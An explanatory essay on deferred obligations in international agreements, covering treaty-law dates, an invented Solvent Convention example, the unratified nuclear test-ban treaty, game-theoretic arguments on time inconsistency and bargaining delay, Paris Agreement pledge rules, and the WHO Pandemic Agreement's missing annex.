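# Deferred obligations in international agreements and the risks of the wait before they apply

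## The dates between a decision and its legal effect

A deferred obligation is a duty that governments agree to now but that their agreement makes binding only later. Treaties contain many of them. Governments may promise to end a practice from a fixed date, to settle the size of a cut at a conference some years later, or to act once enough other states have joined. The wait can be long. Diplomats began negotiating the United Nations convention on the law of the sea in 1973 and adopted it in 1982, but it did not enter into force until 1994, as Rydberg recounts in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2024).

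Implementation lag is the whole time between a decision and the conduct it requires. It includes both planned deferral and delay caused by slow parliaments or reluctance. Telling deferral from the rest of the lag takes care with dates, because a treaty passes through several between the day negotiators finish the text and the day anyone has to behave differently. Most of the rules on those dates are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty on how states make and apply treaties. A conference adopted it in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

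### One treaty from adoption to inspection

Suppose thirty states hold a conference about an industrial solvent that is poisoning the rivers they share. They write a Solvent Convention, which bans discharges from 1 January 2033 and enters into force ninety days after the tenth ratification. Arvia ratifies early, Belmar ratifies late, and Corland signs but does not ratify.

| Step | Date | Who owes what |
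|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1 March 2027 | The procedural clauses apply to all thirty states. Nobody owes anything about solvent. |
| Signature | 1 June 2027 | Arvia, Belmar and Corland must not defeat the treaty's purpose. Corland never owes more than this. |
| Arvia's ratification | 10 May 2028 | Arvia has consented, but the ban does not yet bind it. |
| Tenth ratification | 2 September 2029 | The ninety days begin. |
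| Entry into force | 1 December 2029 | Arvia and nine others must list their solvent plants within thirty days. |
| Entry into force for Belmar | 1 June 2031 | Belmar must do the same. |
| Date of application | 1 January 2033 | All parties must stop discharging. |
| First compliance check | March 2034 | Reviewers read the parties' reports for 2033. No new duty arises. |

The first row reflects Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention, under which some provisions apply from the moment a treaty is adopted. These cover how states consent, the manner and date of entry into force, reservations and the work of the depositary (the office that keeps the original and receives states' documents). Without this rule, a clause requiring ten ratifications for entry into force would have no effect until ten states had ratified.

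Signing a treaty that is subject to ratification authenticates the text and entitles the state to ratify it. However, signing "does not establish consent to be bound", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. States can agree that signature alone will bind them, and they often do in two-party treaties, but the United Nations calls this rare in modern multilateral ones in its handbook on the final clauses of treaties. The time between signature and ratification is meant to let governments win approval at home and pass the laws they will need.

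In treaty law, ratification is an international act that a state normally completes by depositing a document, though people often use the word for a parliament's vote. If Arvia's parliament voted in January 2028 but the government did not deposit the document until May, Arvia would ratify in May. It would then be a "contracting State", one that has consented to be bound whether or not the treaty is in force. It would become a "party" only when the treaty was in force for it. The United Nations handbook's statement that a treaty legally binds a state upon ratification is shorthand that holds only for a treaty already in force.

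A treaty enters into force according to the rule its negotiators wrote. If they wrote none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every negotiating state. This default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General. Most treaties require a set number of ratifications, followed by a wait of thirty days to twelve months, which states can use to pass legislation. For a state that joins once the treaty is in force, such as Belmar, the treaty takes effect on the day the state consents, unless the text also sets a waiting period for late joiners, as the Solvent Convention does.

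On 1 December 2029, the Solvent Convention becomes law for ten states, but at that point they only have to produce a list of plants. (The Chemical Weapons Convention has a real duty of this kind: each party must declare its weapons and facilities within thirty days of the convention's entry into force for it.) The treaty's wording determines when the ban starts. If it sets a calendar date, a state may lose nothing by consenting late, which negotiators may not want. Belmar consented almost three years after Arvia, yet the ban applies to both on the same day. If the text had instead given each party three years from the convention's entry into force for that party, Arvia would have had to stop in December 2032 and Belmar in June 2034.

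The compliance check comes last and does not change any party's duties. If Belmar discharges solvent on 2 January 2033, it is in breach that day, about fourteen months before the review begins.

### Four forms of deferral

The Solvent Convention's ban is an example of deferral to a fixed date. Everyone knows from the start when the duty will bind, and no further decision is needed. Negotiators use fixed dates freely for single duties but seldom for a whole treaty, because they cannot be sure of collecting the necessary consents by a given day. One exception is a 1949 customs agreement that set 1 January 1950 as its start date.

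A second possibility is to leave the duty to the next negotiating round, a scheduled session at which the parties decide again or submit new pledges, as countries do with their climate pledges under the Paris Agreement. The thirty states might have agreed in 2027 only that a conference in 2032 would set a percentage cut. They would then be obliged to hold the conference, but the size of the cut, and whether there was one at all, would depend on its outcome.

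A similar kind of deferral states a duty but leaves part of its content to a later agreement. For example, a treaty might ban discharges "above the limits in Annex B" while Annex B is still blank, and there may be no date for filling it. Under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, the parties adopt a new annex, the depositary informs every party, and a year later the annex enters into force for all those that have not objected in writing. *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* (Klabbers, 2025) adopts the jurist Philip Allott's view that a treaty rarely records a meeting of minds, and that much of treaty law consists of techniques for managing what the parties still dispute. Klabbers develops the point through matters such as reservations and interpretation. A blank annex also fits this view, and seems a plainer case than either because everyone can see what the parties left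 unsettled.

The last form of deferral ends with an event, called a condition or trigger, rather than on a set date. The most common trigger is a number of ratifications, which has ranged from two, for a 1956 convention on slavery, to sixty, for the International Criminal Court. Some treaties also set requirements for which states ratify. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A trigger can also apply to one provision of a treaty that is otherwise in force. The article of the Convention against Torture that lets one state complain about another took effect only once five parties had declared that they accepted it.

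When an obligation depends on a trigger, someone has to establish that the event has happened. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if the ratifying states accounted for two thirds of estimated global consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. The drafters had not defined "estimated global consumption", so the Secretary-General delayed the announcement until the parties had supplied figures confirming that they met the threshold, which they did just in time. The forms can also be combined, as in the protocol's use of both a date and a condition.

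### What lies close to deferral

Slow ratification is delay by a state that has not yet consented. The Solvent Convention, for example, did not require Belmar to wait until 2031. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied such delay as a problem in its own right and looked for its causes, including national wealth and public concern, across 61 environmental treaties that European countries entered into between 1972 and 1992. Her measure was the average number of years from adoption to entry into force. That is a fair measure of lag, but it cannot isolate a government's slowness because it includes any pause the treaty prescribes and, for a state that ratifies early, the time spent waiting for others. Deferral and slow ratification are hard to separate in practice. If a treaty needs ten ratifications to enter into force, that rule is a form of deferral,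 but the length of the wait also depends on how quickly the ten states ratify.

Postponing an agreed date means changing the agreement, which is legally harder than it sounds. Unless the treaty has its own amendment procedure, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies, and an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. If the parties met in 2032 and moved the solvent ban from 2033 to 2036, but Arvia refused, the 2033 date would still apply between Arvia and each of the others. The United Nations handbook warns about this result, in which states belong to different regimes under a single treaty.

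Non-compliance and deferral can look the same to an observer. A barrel of solvent dumped in a river breaks no rule of the Solvent Convention in December 2032, but the same act is a breach in January 2033. If Belmar's parliament has not passed the necessary law by then, Belmar is still in breach, because under Article 27 a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

A non-binding pledge never becomes an obligation, whatever date it carries. The Hague Declaration of 1989 on the environment, which Korula discusses, was a statement of intent by 24 states and had no legal force. However, a text headed "declaration" might be a treaty, because the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation".

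### Two hard cases

A treaty might enter into force in 2030 with a single substantive duty that starts in 2040. The treaty binds its parties from 2030 in the sense that they are no longer free to ignore it, but they do not have to act on the duty until 2040. An obligation is deferred when the requirement to act starts later, so this duty is deferred even though the treaty is already law for its parties. Its interim period (the time in which a rule exists but does not yet bind, in the sense of requiring action) continues after entry into force until the date of application.

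Entry into force still matters a good deal during those ten years. A state that has only signed can leave by making clear that it does not intend to become a party, while a party in 2035 can withdraw only as the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows. The party's obligations in the meantime are less certain. Suppose it reaches 2039 without having built a single replacement plant. One could argue that it has breached the duty to perform treaties in good faith, but performance is not yet due, and it is hard to name a provision the state has broken unless the negotiators included earlier milestones.

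The decision date of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is harder to identify. Its negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, and finished on 9 August 1996 without reaching one. The UN General Assembly instead adopted the text by a vote on 10 September, an unusual route according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty for the United States on 24 September. It had still not taken effect on the thirtieth anniversary of his signature, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

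The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because Article XIV requires 44 named states to ratify it first, followed by a 180-day wait. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and, according to International Atomic Energy Agency data, had nuclear reactors. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide to the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, including 35 of the 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

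Whether this is deferral or slow ratification depends on the state. For states that have ratified and stand by it, the obligation is deferred to a condition, because under the treaty's terms the ban will not bind them until nine others ratify. Their number would have been more than enough under an ordinary threshold, since it is almost three times what the International Criminal Court's statute required. The nine have no deferred obligation, because eight have not consented to one and Russia has withdrawn its consent. Even "slow ratification" overstates the progress of some. Kommersant reports that the first Trump administration announced it would not seek ratification, and that Russia revoked its own to match the American position.

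Article XIV of the test-ban treaty provides only a weak remedy for delay. If the treaty is still not in force after three years, the ratifying states may call a conference to decide by consensus how to speed up ratification, but they cannot shorten the list of states that must ratify first. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 provided a stronger remedy. When it missed its thresholds, the governments that had joined could meet and put it into force among themselves, and they did so in 2003. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, reports on the fourteenth of the test-ban conferences, in September 2025, when the treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. The ratification since then came from Tonga, which is not among the nine listed states that still have to ratify.

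States have largely stopped testing nuclear weapons even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory commission, told the General Assembly in 2026 that there had been fewer than twelve nuclear explosions in three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) calls the treaty functioning and its signatories compliant. "Restraint" would be more accurate than "compliance", because the ban is not yet binding. It is also impossible to tell from these figures how much of the restraint is due to the pending treaty and how much to the testing moratorium alongside it.

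The wait also limits verification. The commission has already built more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities, but Floyd told Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a Kommersant interview, that on-site inspection will become possible only after the treaty enters into force. He was speaking during an exercise in Namibia in which about 250 experts rehearsed the inspection of a simulated nuclear test. President Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and no state can yet use the treaty to send inspectors to check.

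## Why governments agree now to act later

Governments that accept a duty that starts in 2033 give up whatever it would have achieved before then. The case for waiting is that notice lets owners replace equipment when they normally would, knowledge improves in the meantime, poorer states need time, and more states will sign if the duty starts later.

### The four premises and their weak points

The case for giving owners notice depends on the age of their plants. Suppose a plant that uses the solvent lasts twenty years. The invented Solvent Convention gives owners almost six years between its adoption in 2027 and the ban in 2033. The owner of a fourteen-year-old plant can use it until it wears out and then build a clean one, so the ban costs only the difference in price between the two designs. An immediate ban would also have taken away the old plant's last six years of use. Notice helps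 owners of younger plants less, and if ages are spread evenly, only about three plants in ten will wear out before the ban. Owners can also use the notice period to increase the harmful activity, as coal and oil companies may by extracting early. An owner who builds in 2029 will choose the clean design only if they expect the ban to start on time.

The argument from knowledge fits many treaties. When Denmark and Sweden agreed in 1974 to protect the Öresund, the strait between them, they did not know how much pollution it could take before the damage became permanent. They left some of the rules to a joint commission and to later scientific work. *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper by Koremenos (2009), gives this as an example of "uncertainty about the state of the world". Her coders found such uncertainty behind 66 per cent of 145 agreements.

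Waiting for knowledge can lead to large losses when harm is irreversible. Suppose that stopping the discharges costs 10, that the solvent has an even chance of being harmful, and that scientists will know in five years. If the parties can clean up any interim damage for 2, waiting costs 12 if the solvent is harmful and nothing if it is not. The average is 6, so waiting is better than spending 10 now. If instead the river never recovers and the loss is worth 20, waiting costs 15 on average, and the parties should act at once. The answer depends on the numbers because money spent on a needless clean plant is also gone for good. Parties can also learn some things only by trying the rule, so they learn little of this kind before a duty applies. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) compares some agreements to goods whose quality a buyer learns only by using them.

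Poorer states may need years to train inspectors, pass laws and raise money, but a later deadline does not itself provide the money. If Belmar cannot afford clean plants in 2027, it may be no better able to afford them in 2033 unless someone lends or gives it the difference. A longer deadline can also add to the eventual cost. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, describe "leakage", in which production moves to countries that do not limit their emissions. If solvent users move to Belmar because its ban starts later, Belmar will have more plants to close when the ban takes effect.

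Korula advised negotiators to make treaties strict enough to be useful but not so strict that states refuse to ratify them. A distant date is one way to soften a strict rule. A state that wants more time usually has to negotiate it into the treaty's text, because states seldom get it through a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes a provision for one state. Only eleven agreements in Koremenos's 2009 sample had reservations of any kind. One of them had a reservation that postponed a provision until certain conditions were met, and none had one that postponed a provision to a fixed date.

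However, the signatures may mean less than they seem to. A government can sign in 2027 and leave whoever holds office in 2033 to meet the obligations. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* models negotiations in which one government may lose the next election, and cites the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as agreements that a successor may not honour. A treaty can also attract many members because it requires little of them. Koremenos argues that the United States may be willing to ratify permanent human rights treaties because they are vague, and that it arguably committed itself more deeply in a series of temporary coffee agreements.

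### A two-state game

The premises about notice and knowledge both assume that something useful will happen during the wait. A small game shows how much this assumption matters. Arvia and Belmar each decide whether to stop discharging. A state that stops gives up 6, and each of the two states gains 4 because they share the river.

| | Arvia's result if acting costs 6 | Arvia's result if acting costs 3 |
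|---|---|---|
| Both act | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Only Arvia acts | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Only Belmar acts | 4 | 4 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 |

When acting costs 6, each state gains 2 if both act. But Arvia does better by not acting, whatever Belmar does. It gets 4 instead of 2 if Belmar acts, and 0 instead of −2 if Belmar does not. The same is true for Belmar, so neither acts, which is the prisoners' dilemma. Deferral alone does not change this, because in 2033 the two states will face the same payoffs and make the same choice.

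Suppose that investment during the wait cuts the cost to 3. Each state then does better by acting, whether the other acts (5 against 4) or not (1 against 0), so neither needs a treaty to make it act. The same is true of any cost below 4. The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty whose costs fell after the parties had agreed.

If each state must also spend 2 on the investment that lowers its cost of acting from 6 to 3, its total cost is 5, which is still more than the 4 it gets from its own action. A state that invests and acts alone loses 1, but if both states do so, each gains 3. The states therefore face the same dilemma over whether to invest that they previously faced over whether to act.

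A credible date can solve this problem, because firms make most of the investment and their expectations are self-fulfilling. If firms expect a ban in 2033, they will invest 2 beforehand to cut its cost from 6 to 3, and their government will then gain by enforcing it. If they expect a postponement, they will invest nothing, the cost will still be 6, and the government will gain by not enforcing the ban.

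### Time inconsistency

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan today includes a later step that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the standard account. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, and the background paper for the prize treats time inconsistency as the article's key insight.

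On a flood plain, the best outcome is that nobody builds. But once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. A government that could bind itself never to build dams would not need them, since nobody would move in. Similarly, a government is tempted to cancel patent protection once an invention exists so that everyone can use it, but inventors who expected this would invent less.

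In the two-period version, S is society's welfare, π₁ and π₂ are the policies in each period, and x₁ and x₂ are what people do. People choose x₁ with an eye to the later policy. A policymaker who picks π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as settled and chooses the policy for which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0,

where the capital X stands for the way people's decisions respond. The best plan, chosen at the start, adds a term to the left-hand side:

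∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. The two choices agree only if the term is zero. It is not zero for a deferred ban, because governments announce the ban early to change what people build before it applies.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause the problem. A policymaker in 2032 may weigh the whole future correctly and still postpone the ban, because the decisions a firm date would have influenced have already been made. They conclude that governments do better with rules, such as a law against building on the flood plain, than with case-by-case discretion.

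A treaty partly serves as such a rule. An amendment does not normally bind a party that rejects it, so Arvia can hold Belmar to the 2033 date. This protection is weakest if firms everywhere have failed to convert, which is when it is most needed, because every government will then want to postpone and none will object.

Two of the premises also conflict, because advance notice works best if the date is firm, while waiting for knowledge makes sense only if the parties can change course. If scientists found in 2031 that the solvent was safe, keeping the ban would be wasteful. The negotiators could reconcile the two by stating in advance which findings would move the date. This would still be a rule in Kydland and Prescott's sense, because their framework allows policies that depend on observable events.

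### Why long-lasting agreements are harder to reach

If firm rules are useful, one might expect states to make them permanent, and repetition seems to favour this. If Arvia and Belmar play the game every year with a cost of 6, a state that stops acting gains 2 that year but loses 2 in every later year once the other retaliates. States that care enough about the future will therefore keep their word.

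Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this point about enforcement but showed that it has a drawback at the bargaining stage. States must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which to choose. In his model, two states choose between a deal that favours one and a deal that favours the other. Each holds out until one concedes, and both go without the benefits of an agreement in the meantime. The longer the deal will last and the more the states value the future, the more each gains from getting its preferred deal and the longer it is willing to hold out.

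Let x and y be the values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the rate at which states discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r · [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon sets x at 1, y at 0, both costs at 5 and r at 10 per cent a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. The average wait rises to two years if r is 5 per cent and to five years if r is 2 per cent. A fixed end to the gains from cooperation shortens the wait, and an earlier end shortens it more.

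Fearon does not discuss deferral, but it could make the hold-out worse. If the ban will start in 2033 in any case, settling in 2027 instead of 2030 brings the parties little except earlier notice, so they lose little by delaying. In Fearon's example, reducing the loss from having no agreement from 5 a year to 1 raises the average wait from one year to five. But states that think nobody will enforce the duty may settle quickly, since they have no reason to bargain hard over terms they do not intend to keep. It is therefore hard to tell from a quick agreement on a distant date whether the parties intend to comply.

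Fearon's result is weaker when states can offer any compromise. Standard models then predict immediate agreement if the states know each other's costs, but long waits are possible if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. His look at the evidence was only preliminary, and he listed other causes of slow talks, including technical complexity and the time leaders need to build support at home. Tingley, another political scientist, reaches a related conclusion for cases in which bargaining strength will shift. The side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so the more the other side values the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful course now.

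### Limited duration and renegotiation

Many states respond by agreeing for a few years at a time. Koremenos reports in her later book, also called *The Continent of International Law*, that the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones. Her work belongs to a research programme called rational design, which she set out with Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal in 2001. Its premise is that states choose a treaty's clauses to fit the problem they face. The conjecture with the most support in their joint volume was that greater uncertainty leads states to want more flexibility.

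Koremenos's best case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and did not want to be held to their current ones. A permanent division would have been almost impossible to agree, but both sides could accept a temporary one because they would divide the market again later, as they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one. Koremenos concludes that an end date can make a commitment more credible, because each state finds it worth keeping for as long as it lasts.

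She tests the idea on 234 randomly chosen agreements from 1925 to 2004 and finds that states use finite durations more when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less when finite durations are burdensome. One team coded the problems behind the agreements and another coded the clauses, so that neither could fit its answers to the other's. Coding uncertainty still required judgement, and coders often relied on historical background because the negotiators left no record of their reasons.

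Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models how parties learn from experience who gains most from an agreement and then renegotiate it. She finds the same pattern in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This approach is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then cannot tell how well it is working. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become stronger will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a sunset clause.

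All this is only indirect evidence about deferral, because it concerns when agreements end, not when their duties start. A short agreement that applies at once has one advantage over a deferred duty, because the parties act and learn in the meantime. But it is a poor substitute where compliance requires long-term capital investment, because an owner has little reason to build a clean plant that will last twenty years to satisfy a rule that may lapse in five.

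### Pledges in the laboratory

States can also make non-binding promises to act later and rely on peer pressure to ensure they are kept. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 195 students in Germany, in 39 groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, plus a fund of €19 that they could not contribute. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

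The incentives resemble those in the game of Arvia and Belmar with a cost of 6. Above the threshold, each extra chip cuts the chance of losing €20 by two percentage points. Giving up a red chip therefore returns about €0.45 to the student and €2.25 to the group, so a student who cares only about money keeps it.

Each group first set its target at the median of its members' proposals. The students then made non-binding pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

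In every version, pledges fell short of the target on average and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading clearly raised the targets in two of the versions, and there was weaker evidence that it raised pledges in all three. It had much less effect on contributions. Contributions rose most when students knew that the grades would follow at the end. They were then 19 per cent higher than without grading, and the average risk of the loss fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Even this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.112), and with nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed or exaggerated a moderate effect.

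Early contributions separated the high-contributing groups from the low-contributing ones more sharply than pledges did. In the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips, members gave an average of 12.6 chips each in the first stage. In the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer, they gave 5.8, although those groups had pledged almost 75 chips in total. When one or two members gave little at first, others cut back in the second stage. If governments behave similarly, a pledge for 2033 with no visible action before then deprives willing governments of the evidence they need to keep going.

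In another laboratory study, *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, the delay comes before the agreement. Players bargain over shares of a fixed amount of emissions in repeated rounds, with significant losses if they keep failing to agree. Barrett and Dannenberg's students pledged first and contributed later, but within a single session, and nothing they did in between could lower the cost of giving up a red chip. In a closer test of deferral, players could invest during the wait, and some would know that the group might vote to postpone the payment.

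## Obligations left to a later negotiating round

When governments leave a duty to a later negotiating round, their only definite obligation to one another is to meet. The rules for climate pledges, the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement and a plan to charge ships for their emissions all depended on such meetings. By December 2026, most of the climate rules had a start date, the Pandemic Agreement still lacked an annex, and the shipping plan was weaker than when the wait began.

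### What a climate pledge has to contain

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016. Each party must submit a climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. Each country chooses how much to promise. Article 4 requires it to include the information others need to understand the pledge, but the negotiators in Paris did not settle what that information was. They left that to the CMA, the meeting of the agreement's parties held alongside the annual UN climate summit (COP).

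Three years after adopting the Paris Agreement, the parties settled what a country must report about its pledge. They did so at Katowice, Poland, in *Decision 4/CMA.1* (2018), under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks from a developing-country viewpoint, the list in the decision's annex includes a numerical reference point, how the latest global review of progress influenced the pledge, and why the country considers its pledge fair. The reference point matters most to anyone checking a pledge, because a promise to cut emissions by 30 per cent means little until the country states its baseline, the level from which it will measure the cut.

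This guidance is mandatory only for a country's second and later pledges. The parties merely encouraged its use for first pledges, because most governments had written theirs in 2015, before there were any rules. But governments also had to renew or update those pledges by 2020, about two years after Katowice, and the parties could have made the guidance mandatory then. Most countries' second pledges were due in 2025, more than six years after the decision.

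The duty to supply information is still flexible, because countries provide it only "as applicable" to their pledges. Third World Network interprets this wording as reflecting the different kinds of pledge that developed and developing countries make. A country that pledges a list of policies but no emissions target has no base year to report.

Countries' first pledges also covered different periods, some ending in 2025 and most in 2030. BusinessGreen's *Global alignment of climate plans pushed to 2041 in UN draft* explains that common time frames would let people compare pledges and would put governments under pressure to do more. Under the draft, which major emerging economies had proposed, the common periods would not have started until 2041. In Decision 6/CMA.1, the Katowice meeting chose 2031 instead, but it did not agree how long each period should be. At Glasgow in 2021, the parties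 settled on five years in Decision 6/CMA.3, which encourages countries to submit a pledge in 2025 that runs to 2035, another in 2030 that runs to 2040, and so on. Countries must therefore use common time frames from 2031, but they are only encouraged to use five-year ones, and a country that pledged for ten years would probably not break any rule.

| Rule | Decision | First pledge affected | First year of action affected | Wait |
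|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in pledges | December 2018 | Due in 2025 | 2031 | 12 years |
| Start of common time frames | December 2018 | Due in 2025 | 2031 | 12 years |
| Five-year length (encouraged) | November 2021 | Due in 2025 | 2031 | 9 years |
| Features of pledges | None known by December 2026 | Due in 2030 at the earliest | 2036 at the earliest | Unknown |

The wait for the information and time-frame rules is fifteen years, counted from the Paris conference. Some of this is unavoidable, because a pledge for 2031 to 2035 has to be made before 2031 if ministries and companies are to plan around it. The rest comes from the five-year cycle. A rule that just misses one round of pledges has to wait for the next, so a delay of a few months in the talks can postpone the rule by five years.

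### An agenda item without content

The last row of the table concerns "features", the characteristics a pledge must have, as distinct from the information a country must disclose about it. Under a rule on information, a country with an emissions target has to state its base year. A rule on features could require the country to have an emissions target, or one that covers its whole economy. Such a rule would limit each government's freedom to decide what to promise, the principle that made the Paris Agreement possible, which helps explain why the parties have found features harder to agree on than information.

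In 2015 the Paris conference asked for further guidance on the features of nationally determined contributions. At Katowice in 2018 the parties noted that the Paris Agreement already set out some features, and they put off further discussion until 2024. When they resumed in Baku, UNFCCC's *Further guidance on features of nationally determined contributions* (2024), a draft dated 19 November, noted that parties had expressed views. The parties were still negotiating when to hold further talks, and one option in the draft was to continue in 2025, hold a technical session in June 2026 and finish in November 2026.

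The November 2026 meeting was in Antalya, Türkiye, alongside COP31. No decision on features appears in either of two detailed accounts of its results, Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* and a report by the Indian magazine Down To Earth (2026). Guidance agreed in 2027 or 2028 could still shape the pledges due in 2030. If it comes after those pledges, the first year it can affect is 2041, the year the parties rejected as a start for common time frames.

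### What COP31 carried forward

COP31 ended on 22 November 2026, almost fifty hours late, without a cover decision, the overarching text in which a summit usually sets out its political message. The Turkish and Australian presidencies had proposed two such decisions, together called the Antalya Pact. The last draft acknowledged that warming was likely to pass 1.5°C, but did not mention fossil fuels explicitly and kept references to carbon capture. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. UN climate decisions require consensus, so the pact has no standing.

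The parties had separate items on their agenda, however, and could decide these one at a time. Mail & Guardian reports the following results:

- They extended a work programme on just transition, which deals with the effects of climate policy on workers and communities, until November 2029.
- They agreed to set up a separate Just Transition Mechanism in phases, but not what it will do or who will run it. Officials will work on a draft in June 2027 for the next summit, in Ethiopia.
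- They adopted a decision on a climate finance programme without agreeing on its scope.
- They created a task force to continue work on 59 indicators of adaptation to climate change, but failed to agree on a baseline for tripling adaptation finance.
- They adopted no decision on extending the Mitigation Work Programme, which concerns emission cuts, or on a forum about the side effects of climate measures.

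Most of these results are further deferrals. For example, the parties have agreed to create the Just Transition Mechanism but have left almost everything else about it to a later meeting.

The Mitigation Work Programme is in a weaker position than the item on features because it may expire. The parties had set it to run until 2026, and *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026), from the American climate policy institute C2ES, warned that it would end that year unless they decided otherwise. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision, according to a Centre for Science and Environment summary published by Down To Earth. Blocking guidance on features only prolongs the lack of guidance, but blocking an extension may end an existing programme, which its supporters would then need consensus to revive. The parties have left the programme for further discussion, so they may still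 extend it.

None of this changes the duty to submit a pledge in 2030, which is part of the Paris Agreement itself and needs no new decision.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing to later negotiation. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will then need sixty ratifications to enter into force. The annex was due in May 2026, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that member states now intend to put it to the Assembly in May 2027. If the Assembly adopts it then, states will first be able to sign the agreement two years after it was adopted.

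The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequence data with laboratories elsewhere, and would get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Article 12 of the agreement already sets the main figure. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the World Health Organization as it comes off the line, at least half of it as a donation. The remaining questions are mostly about who is bound and how, including which users of the data must sign a contract, what they owe outside an emergency, and whether anyone can use the data anonymously.

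Both groups of states want an annex, but each has reasons to wait for a better one.

| | Gains from holding out | Losses from holding out |
|---|---|---|
| States that expect to supply samples and need vaccines | They keep their main bargaining asset until the benefits are firm. | They have no assured share of production, and the rest of the agreement stays closed to them too. |
| States with large manufacturers | Their companies remain free to sell to whom they like. | They have no assurance that samples and data will arrive quickly. |

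The agreement cannot open for signature without the annex. This prevents states with manufacturers from ratifying the parts they like and letting the talks on benefits stall. It also lets either side in those talks delay provisions unrelated to pathogens or vaccines, since those provisions cannot take effect on their own.

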